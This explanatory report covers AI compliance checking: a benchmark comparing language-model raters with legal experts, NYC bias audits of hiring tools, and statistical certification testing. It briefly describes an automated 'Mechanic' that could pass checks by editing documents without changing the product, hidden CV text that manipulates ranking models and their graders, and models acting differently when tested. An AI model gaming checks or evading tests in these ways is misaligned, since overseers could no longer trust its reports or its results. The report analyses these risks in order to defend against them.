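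2. For each system and each of five articles (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15), it wrote profiles stating whether and how the system breached the article.
3. It wrote an excerpt to match each profile, in the style of a supplier setting out facts without commenting on their legality.

The researchers intended a third of the excerpts to comply and the rest to contain subtle violations. Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, rated the excerpts, with three raters per excerpt. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 to 5 and explained each score. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

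The experts agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.651, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One excerpt, on risk management for a credit-scoring system, received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict rater and one unusually lenient one. Leaving them out would have raised the agreement score to 0.786.

Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared their scores with the median expert score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest overall, matching the median exactly in 60% of cases and differing by more than one point in only 7 of the 120. The weakest, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and 2% lower. Scoring too high is the more dangerous error. Telling another lenient model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but also reduced its agreement with the experts.

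Gemini's agreement with the median was 0.863, but this does not show that it was better than the experts at 0.651, because the two figures are different statistics and a median smooths out the quirks of individual raters. The researchers also ran a fairer comparison on 60 excerpts, testing whether a model agreed with the remaining experts at least about as well as the expert it would replace. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. The best models of 2025 could therefore already stand in for some legally trained raters on this task. Newer models may match the median more closely, but a closer match means little when the experts are split between 1 and 5.

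A more serious limitation for certification is that a high score on the benchmark does not show whether a model would notice a false statement. Marino and colleagues' instructions for inventing violations ruled out errors in the documentation itself, such as "lies or missing details", so every excerpt was supposed to describe its fictional system truthfully. This is a sensible way to test legal judgement, but the researchers warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable assessment.

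### Computational compliance

Marino and Lane, who both worked on AIReg-Bench, want software to repair violations as well as find them. In their design for "computational compliance", an "Inspector" checks the AI system for violations and a "Mechanic" tries to fix them, for instance by filtering the training data, retraining the model or editing the documentation. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violations. If the cycle does not end, the software might pause the AI system.

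They require the Inspector's information to cover everything relevant to the law, reflect the system's current state, and be verifiable if it comes from somebody the user has no reason to trust. An auditor or regulator could run the Inspector as an outside check, but might then see less of the system and give the Mechanic a vaguer diagnosis.

Marino and Lane acknowledge that some duties depend on unsolved technical problems and that researchers lack agreed measures for concepts such as bias. An Inspector cannot measure compliance if people have no method for doing so. The proposal also assumes that software can encode compliance, often as a yes or no, and Marino and Lane admit that real grey areas would jeopardise it. The credit-scoring excerpt that received scores of 1, 5 and 5 suggests that such areas exist.

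Another danger is that the Mechanic can edit documents without changing the product. If the Inspector reads only text, the Mechanic could most easily address inadequate human oversight by rewriting the description of it, and the cycle would end with the product unchanged. Marino and Lane call for Inspectors that examine models, datasets and documents together, which would make this harder.

### Whether the supplier's statements are true

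Suppose the documentation of the CV-ranking product states that engineers tested the current version on 4,000 CVs and found a gap of two percentage points between qualified men and women. A document checker can detect that another page gives the number of CVs as 3,200, that the test is dated before the version, or that "qualified" is never defined. But if the supplier invented the test and described it consistently, the checker has nothing to compare the description with.

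Consistency used to be some evidence of honesty, because inventing a long and coherent technical file took a lot of work. Language models have made inventing one much easier. Tao and colleagues expect auditors to find it harder to detect inaccuracies in compliance documents as professional-looking ones become easier to produce.

Defenders of these tools can point out that human auditors also work from documents. Yang and colleagues note that most regulatory audits of AI systems use documentation as their main evidence, and some of the six compliance experts interviewed for AIReg-Bench said that a single technical document can serve as that main evidence. Human auditors also sample records instead of reading them all, and a supplier can fabricate evidence for a person as well as for a program. Human audits are not a very high standard either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of mathematical methods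 for checking information, cites research that found audits of AI systems inconsistent and technically shallow.

A human signature does not guarantee that a file is true. But the interviewed experts described long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, and a human auditor can ask an engineer to open the test server or choose a record that the supplier did not expect to show. If 20 of a supplier's 400 test records are false, an auditor who picks 30 at random and compares them with the server has about an 80% chance of catching at least one false record, but may catch none by only reading them.

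Software with access to the server could compare all 400. The main weakness of document checkers is therefore that they cannot access anything outside the file. Better evidence would reduce this weakness, as the table shows for the CV-ranking product.

| Supplier's statement | What a document checker can find | Evidence that would test the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The model orders 87% of pairs correctly | A different figure elsewhere in the file | A new test of the version on sale |
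| Every version passed a bias test before release | A missing report or an impossible date | Signed records made by the test server, with the time and exact version |
| Recruiters can overrule the ranking and do so | No description of how they do it | Employers' logs, and observation of recruiters at work |
| Retraining follows the documented plan | A plan without limits or deadlines | Release logs, compared with the versions customers received |

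Each kind of evidence has gaps. A digital signature can show who issued a test record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the test was good. The supplier might also have run the test twenty times and kept the best result, so the server should record every run. An assessor with access to the running product can submit matched CVs and compare the results. This is probably the best check on a claim about behaviour, but it reveals little about where the training data came from.

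Some developers are trying to produce such evidence automatically. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) states that evidence is often six months old when an auditor asks for it. It describes software that generates compliance records while a model is training, which its developers tried on a credit-scoring model and a medical-imaging system. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) proposes splitting a machine-written document into separate claims and linking each one to its evidence, such as a test result or a line in a log. An auditor could then pick claims and check them at the source, though the paper describes the resulting map of claims as "deliberately not a guarantee of truth".

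The supplier may not know the truth either if its CV-ranking product uses another company's language model. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) explains that the supplier then largely has to rely on that company's documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) examined a hiring product of this kind and turned Articles 9 to 15 into questions about the evidence a supplier needs. It concluded that the Act only partly guarantees that the supplier will receive information from the model's developer.

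Public documentation often does little to fill the gap. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) looked at descriptions of models, datasets and applications on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found 1,394 that mentioned the AI Act. In 1,128 of them, the mention was a short statement about compliance or responsibility, which typically said who had to comply but not how they did so. A supplier who builds on such a model may repeat a false statement in good faith, and a checker that reads only the supplier's file will accept it.

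## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 turned an ethical aim, that hiring software should not discriminate by race or sex, into a calculation that employers must publish. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An outside auditor does the calculation, normally from records of how the software treated real applicants, so an employer cannot comply just by describing its tool.

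### What the law requires

New York City bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law and final rule, both reproduced in City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), place this duty on the employer or agency that uses the tool, not on the company that sells it. An employer may ask the seller for an audit, and several employers can share one, but any employer that has already used the tool must give the auditor its own data.

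The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or the supplier, or have a financial interest in either. The law does not establish accreditation for auditors.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish on its website:

- the date of the audit and the source of the data;
- the number of applicants in each category of race and sex, with their selection rates and impact ratios;
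- the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown;
- the date on which it began using the tool.

It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

The law sets no passing score. An employer whose software shortlists men at twice the rate of women complies by publishing that fact, and does not have to fix the software or offer candidates another way to apply. Other laws against discrimination still apply. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

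Many tools fall outside the law. It covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV-ranking product's score 60% of the weight needs an audit, but another employer using the same product does not if it gives the score 40% and an interview 60%. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool.

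### The impact ratio

The auditor's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose the CV-ranking product selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 45 of 250 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for each racial and ethnic category and for each combination of race and sex.

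Combining sex and race can reveal a gap that the broader categories hide. In an illustration in the city's rule, the lowest ratio is 0.98 for sex and 0.84 for race, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79. Ratios for small groups may mean little, however. The tool selected seven of only 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule also lets auditors leave out the ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as Native American women do here.

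When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked at Holistic AI, which sells such audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, but a recruiter who sees only the top 20 applicants might see 18 men and 2 women.

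Software can do all of this arithmetic. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program they built to do it at the auditing company Eticas.ai. They discuss difficulties such as determining which data the law requires, which groups it counts, and whether the data are reliable.

Auditors calculated impact ratios differently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 54% of the 116 audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

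### The four-fifths rule

Readers of an audit usually compare its ratios with 0.8, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intended it. The ratio of 0.60 in the example would therefore invite an investigation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, calls this four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 does not mention the rule but requires the figures needed to apply it.

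A ratio above 0.8 does not establish that hiring is lawful or fair, partly because it contains no information about the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the question under civil rights law for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A program that chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio of about 1.00 in a large sample, even though it would measure nothing the job requires. A low ratio can be lawful if the employer shows that the requirement behind it is related to the job and necessary. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices with a disparate impact, another name for adverse impact.

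The audit required by Local Law 144 also does not cover age or disability, so it would not have measured the bias in the EEOC's first case about algorithmic bias in hiring. iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle that case, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants.

Missing data can also change the result. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked one or both for some applicants. Suppose a product selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 30 people of unknown sex. If all 30 were women and were rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45/130, or 35%, and the ratio would be 0.69. If all 30 were women and were selected, the ratio would be 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds wherever an audit gave the number of unknowns, and found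 that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Finally, the ratio may not describe what a particular employer does with the scores. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Employers set different cut-offs, and auditors may pool data from many employers and jobs. If a product shortlists 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs, the pooled ratio is 1.00 even though the ratio within each job is 0.50. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford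 study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

### Conflicts between fairness measures

An auditor could add other measures, but they cannot all come out equal. The impact ratio takes no account of who is qualified, and a comparison of qualified applicants may give the opposite verdict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending, that such conflicts follow from arithmetic. For any group,

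FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

In hiring, the terms would mean:

- **p**, the base rate: the share of the group's applicants who are qualified;
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value: the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified;
- **FNR**, the false-negative rate: the share of qualified applicants whom the product rejects;
- **FPR**, the false-positive rate: the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists.

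The formula follows from counting the people shortlisted. In a group of N applicants, the product shortlists pN(1−FNR) qualified people. By the definition of PPV, it also shortlists (1−PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each qualified one. Dividing the number of unqualified people on the shortlist by the total number of unqualified applicants, (1−p)N, gives the FPR.

Suppose a hiring tool screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and 50% of the first group and 20% of the second are qualified. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.8 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.2 for both groups.

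| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 200/1,000 = 20% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. No adjustment can remove this difference while the base rates, PPV and FNR stay unchanged. The impact ratio for group B is 0.40, far below four-fifths. To raise it to 0.80 without changing group A's shortlist, the product would have to shortlist 400 people from group B, at most 200 of whom could be qualified. At least half of group B's shortlist would then be unqualified, compared with a fifth of group A's.

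Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a general version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% are qualified. The second is that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unqualified people do too. No score can meet all three conditions unless both groups have the same share of qualified people or the score predicts perfectly.

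A program can calculate all of these measures and the trade-offs involved in equalising any of them, but it cannot determine which mistake is worse or who should bear it. It also needs base rates from an outside source. If past recruiters judged fewer members of group B qualified because of prejudice, the true rate might be 50% in both groups, and a measure based on the 20% figure would treat the effect of prejudice as lack of ability. This is a good argument for the city's choice of selection rates, which anyone can calculate without trusting a recruiter's opinion of who was qualified. But legislators and officials made that choice, and the auditor's software only applies it.

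### What researchers found on employers' websites

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for them as applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses.

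These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law does not cover its software, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They also wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

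The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. According to Wright and colleagues, some interviewees said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but clients have a clear motive to withhold a bad result. Fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would help the plaintiff win.

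In the larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios and is counted if any of them is below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

Some of the audits contained little evidence about the tool. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants' records, which the rule allows when there are too few records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither result is clearly connected to how the tool treats people. A third auditor gave tools "passes" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published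 audit in which that firm had failed anything. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer keeps using the tool.

### Enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the agency's procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and repeated one of the agency's compliance reviews.

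Auditors called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls, so they never reached the agency. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The agency had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers posted the results. Officials had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but had used neither. All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, so even a thorough review would have missed employers that had published nothing.

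Sources disagree on whether the agency may proactively look for violations. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement but the agency rarely attempts it. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

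The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly deadline and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

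Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the agency in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded its budget and staff. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, the agency also has a new research and analytics division, and its early priorities include algorithmic decision-making alongside pricing and subscriptions. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes how the city is moving more broadly from warning about AI to a more concrete strategy for regulating its effects on workers and consumers. Better staffing should help the agency handle complaints and read audits, but it will not by itself identify which employers use such tools, since Local Law 144 does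 not require them to register.

### The case for a narrow audit

New York's audits are narrow, but the law forces employers to publish the results. Without that data, Gerchick and colleagues could not have shown that auditors had used random scores, or compared tools and years. They have released their dataset and code. The EU AI Act leaves suppliers of hiring tools to assess themselves and does not require them to publish selection rates by race and sex, so an outsider in Europe could not repeat this analysis.

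The law may also change what employers do before they publish anything. Wright and colleagues criticize the law, but they think its most likely benefit is that employers have to measure what their tools do, discuss the results and consider whether they need the tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether the change made its hiring fairer, because the law does not require an impact ratio for human recruiters.

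Employers largely choose whether to contribute to the public data, which weakens this defence. If those with low ratios tend to keep them private, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is, and more audits of the same kind will not correct the error. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, to be published in one place in a machine-readable format. Employers should also have to keep old audits available, since some have replaced them with new ones at the same web address. Wright and colleagues would define the law's scope by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the score. They also raise the possibility of a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for what they publish. More employers would probably publish as a result, but rejected applicants might no longer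 be able to use the figures in court.

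## What a passed test proves about how often a model fails

New York's bias audits describe applicants whom an employer has already screened. To predict how a model will treat future cases, a tester needs a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. From the results, a computer can calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails, with a known risk that the true rate is higher. The inspection company TÜV Austria has built its TRUSTED AI certification scheme around this kind of test.

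### The TRUSTED AI scheme

TÜV Austria began work on the scheme in 2019 with Johannes Kepler University Linz, and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg joined them in 2022. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets out the theory. Programmers write the rules of conventional software and can sometimes prove them correct, but nobody can predict from the training process how a large neural network will behave. It may handle three or four cases properly and fail on another that lies between them. Developers therefore have to measure how often it fails, much as a clinical trial measures whether a drug works. A valid measurement needs a domain of use defined precisely enough to draw random samples from, minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain.

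TÜV AUSTRIA's *Solution* describes six stages of certification. The assessors check the catalogue of requirements, then read the developer's documents and interview its staff. They next carry out a technical inspection of the model and its protection against manipulation. TÜV AUSTRIA then issues the certificate, audits the system every year and certifies it again after three years.

The scheme currently accepts only supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, such as photographs of metal parts labelled "scratched" or "intact". A CV-ranking model trained on recruiters' past decisions might qualify, but a general-purpose chatbot would not.

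*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, by Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), describes the catalogue in detail. The catalogue also covers software security, ethics and data protection, because they think performance tests alone cannot settle whether a system is safe. They state that the scheme is not accredited and does not replace an assessment by a notified body under the EU AI Act. In September 2026, the partners' joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, told companies that they could get certified without waiting for the European standards, according to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026). This is true, but the certificate gives a supplier no presumption of conformity.

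### What experts decide before the test

People first have to describe the domain in words. Schweighofer and colleagues want the description to cover where and how customers will use the system, which technical conditions its inputs must meet, and how to draw a random sample.

Their example is a system that looks for scratches in painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the system judges every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour, an accuracy of 80% means that the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. The first sample estimates how often the system errs on the factory's output, while the second gives more weight to errors on the rarer colour. The supplier of the CV-ranking product would face the same choice between sampling each occupation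 in proportion to its number of applications and sampling equally from each.

Experts derive the minimum performance from a risk analysis. They can include limits on differences between groups, so the same statistical test can cover fairness. Assessors separately judge requirements that have no numerical threshold.

Readers may still interpret a written domain definition differently. Schweighofer and colleagues propose reading it as an average informed user would, which is similar to the approach courts use in product liability cases. Software cannot settle whether a slightly blurred photograph belongs to the domain if the definition leaves that open.

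The test cases must also be new to the model and its developers. One study of pneumonia detection used 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. The researchers first split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the validation data. The model had memorised features of individual patients, and its results got worse once the researchers split the data by patient. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them could always leak into training. They also argue that the phrase "sufficiently representative", which was in the draft AI Act and remains in the final version, means nothing for test data unless someone draws the data at random after training.

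### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a system must be right at least 90% of the time and gets 94 of 100 test cases right. Schweighofer and colleagues calculate that a system with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least this well about 12% of the time. The usual limit is 5%, so the system fails. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, that probability drops to about 3% and the system passes. By the same method, a CV-ranking model that orders 87% of pairs correctly would need roughly 900 independent pairs to show that it meets a minimum of 85%.

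For serious failures, the acceptable rate is much lower, and the simplest plan is to run many cases and accept the model only if none of them fails. Let p be the true probability of failure in one case. The model then gets through one case with probability 1 − p, and through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

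(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit on p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failure in 300 cases can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that p is below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence takes 2,995 tests without a failure.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases would get through 2,995 tests without a failure only 5% of the time. The probability that this particular model fails less often than that is a different number, because it also depends on how often such models usually fail.

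If the tester allows one failure, the equation must include the probability of exactly one:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The table shows how many tests each plan takes. Its last column is for a grader that misses a fifth of all failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failure seen | One failure seen | No failure seen, but grader misses a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 373 |
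| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 3,744 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 37,446 |

Good models can fail these tests too. A model that fails once in 3,000 cases fails only a third as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it has just a 37% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. With 4,740 tests and one failure allowed, its chance of passing rises to 53%. But the tester has to choose the plan in advance. A tester who starts with 2,995 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 4,740 has almost an 8% chance of passing a model that fails once in 1,000 cases, instead of 5%.

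### When the grader misses failures

The formula applies only to failures that the tester notices. Testers often use a language model to grade written answers, and it will miss some errors. If it misses a fifth of failures at random, the tester sees failures at a rate of 0.8p, so n must satisfy (1 − 0.8p)^n = 0.05, which requires a quarter more tests. If the tester doesn't know about the misses and stops at 2,995 tests, a clean result rules out only failure rates above 1 in 800.

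Testers can estimate the grader's miss rate by planting known failures among the outputs and counting how many it catches. This estimate is uncertain too. If the grader catches 40 of 50 planted failures, its true miss rate may be as high as about 32%, so a cautious tester would run about 4,400 tests.

A grader's misses do more damage when they follow a pattern than when they are random. Suppose the CV-ranking product summarizes each applicant, and the grader never checks whether the applicant holds the degree mentioned in the summary. Running more tests would then never reveal invented degrees. False alarms are less dangerous because people can recheck the cases that the grader flags.

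### Deaths per mile

A computer can run 3,000 tests of a CV-ranking model overnight, but testing for much rarer failures can take years. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, shows this for self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

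A test with no deaths is the most favourable case, because any death would raise the number of miles needed. Estimating self-driving cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a 5-billion-mile test would have only an even chance of showing it, and an 80% chance would take more than 11 billion miles. If they were 5% safer, an 80% chance would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety".

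Injuries are common enough to test for, since 3.9 million miles without one would match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. However, people do not report every injury, and the true human rate may be about 103. A company that records every injury in its own cars would therefore look worse than it should in a comparison with the reported human rate.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that there is no reason to assume a fleet of only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size would consist largely of cars that customers were already using, so the public would bear the risk while the evidence was collected.

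Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. But the calculation also requires that nobody dies and that the same software drives every mile. A company that keeps improving its software has driven far fewer miles with the latest version.

Waymo's record on ordinary crashes is much stronger evidence. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The advantage may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less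 Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

A record of no crashes can mislead when few were expected. Waymo, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), says that a typical driver covering the same miles in Atlanta would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and that its cars had none. But a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

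### Safety cases

Because nobody can collect enough miles before launch, companies now argue for safety with several kinds of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include simulations, scenario tests, engineering analysis and experience on the road. Waymo uses a safety case to judge whether its software is ready, and uses crash data as a check afterwards. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) likewise presents crash rates as one of several contributions to growing confidence.

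Regulators have taken a similar approach. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with scenario tests, and require manufacturers to report on safety once the vehicles are in use. Kalra and Paddock had earlier recommended pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

Software can run millions of simulated miles for a safety case, and testers can concentrate on dangerous situations. Nessler and colleagues accept simulated cases and extra sampling from critical regions, provided the tester adjusts the calculation and justifies it mathematically. For example, if one mile in 10,000 involves a child near the road, a tester can draw half the cases from such miles and give them less weight in the final failure rate. But somebody has to judge whether simulated children behave like real ones and whether the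 list of dangerous situations is complete.

### When the evidence stops applying

The limit of 3/n depends on four assumptions: the cases are a random sample of real use, they are independent, the version in use is the one tested, and the grader is right. Testers can violate independence without noticing. A hundred CVs form 4,950 pairs, but a single CV that the model misreads appears in 99 of them, so the pairs provide far fewer than 4,950 independent tests.

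An update breaks the assumption that the model stays fixed, whether or not the law counts it as a substantial modification. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that test results hold only for the exact parameters tested, and that retraining can make a network lose abilities. An update can also make the grader less reliable, for instance if the new version writes longer answers whose errors are harder to spot.

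Retesting every new version also makes it more likely that an inadequate model eventually passes. A model that only just misses the requirement has up to a 5% chance of passing each test. If a supplier submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes can reach 64%. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among the planned versions beforehand. With five versions, the tester would allow the first a 1% risk of wrongly passing. The second would also get 1%, plus the first version's 1% if that version passed. At a 1% risk, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 4,603 tests without a failure, compared with 2,995 at 5%. A supplier that retrains its CV-ranking model every month would therefore need a lot of fresh test data.

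A new group of users makes the old sample unrepresentative. Suppose the product misreads one German CV in 2,000 and one Polish CV in 50. If 1% of the CVs in the domain are Polish, the overall failure rate is about 0.07%, which is below 1 in 1,000. A customer who receives equal numbers of German and Polish CVs would see a rate of about 1%, although the model has not changed. The original test could easily have missed this weakness. A sample of 2,995 would contain about 30 Polish CVs, and the model would have a better than even chance of reading them all correctly. A grader that works well in German may also miss errors in Polish.

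Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much a model's error rate can rise when it is used in a new domain. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, the rise cannot exceed the distance between the old and new domains, meaning the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any set of inputs. This limit is weak for rare failures, because a shift of one percentage point could in the worst case raise a failure rate from 0.1% to 1.1%. Still, software can monitor the inputs for such shifts without knowing the correct answers, and a person can then check a sample to see whether the shift does harm.

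Attackers choose inputs that make the model fail instead of sampling at random. An applicant who discovers that a line of hidden text puts any CV at the top of the ranking can use it every time and tell others. The failures are then no longer independent, and a fault that would occur once in a million ordinary applications could occur every day. If the hidden text also fools the automated grader, nobody will count these failures. Test results also fail to represent real use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

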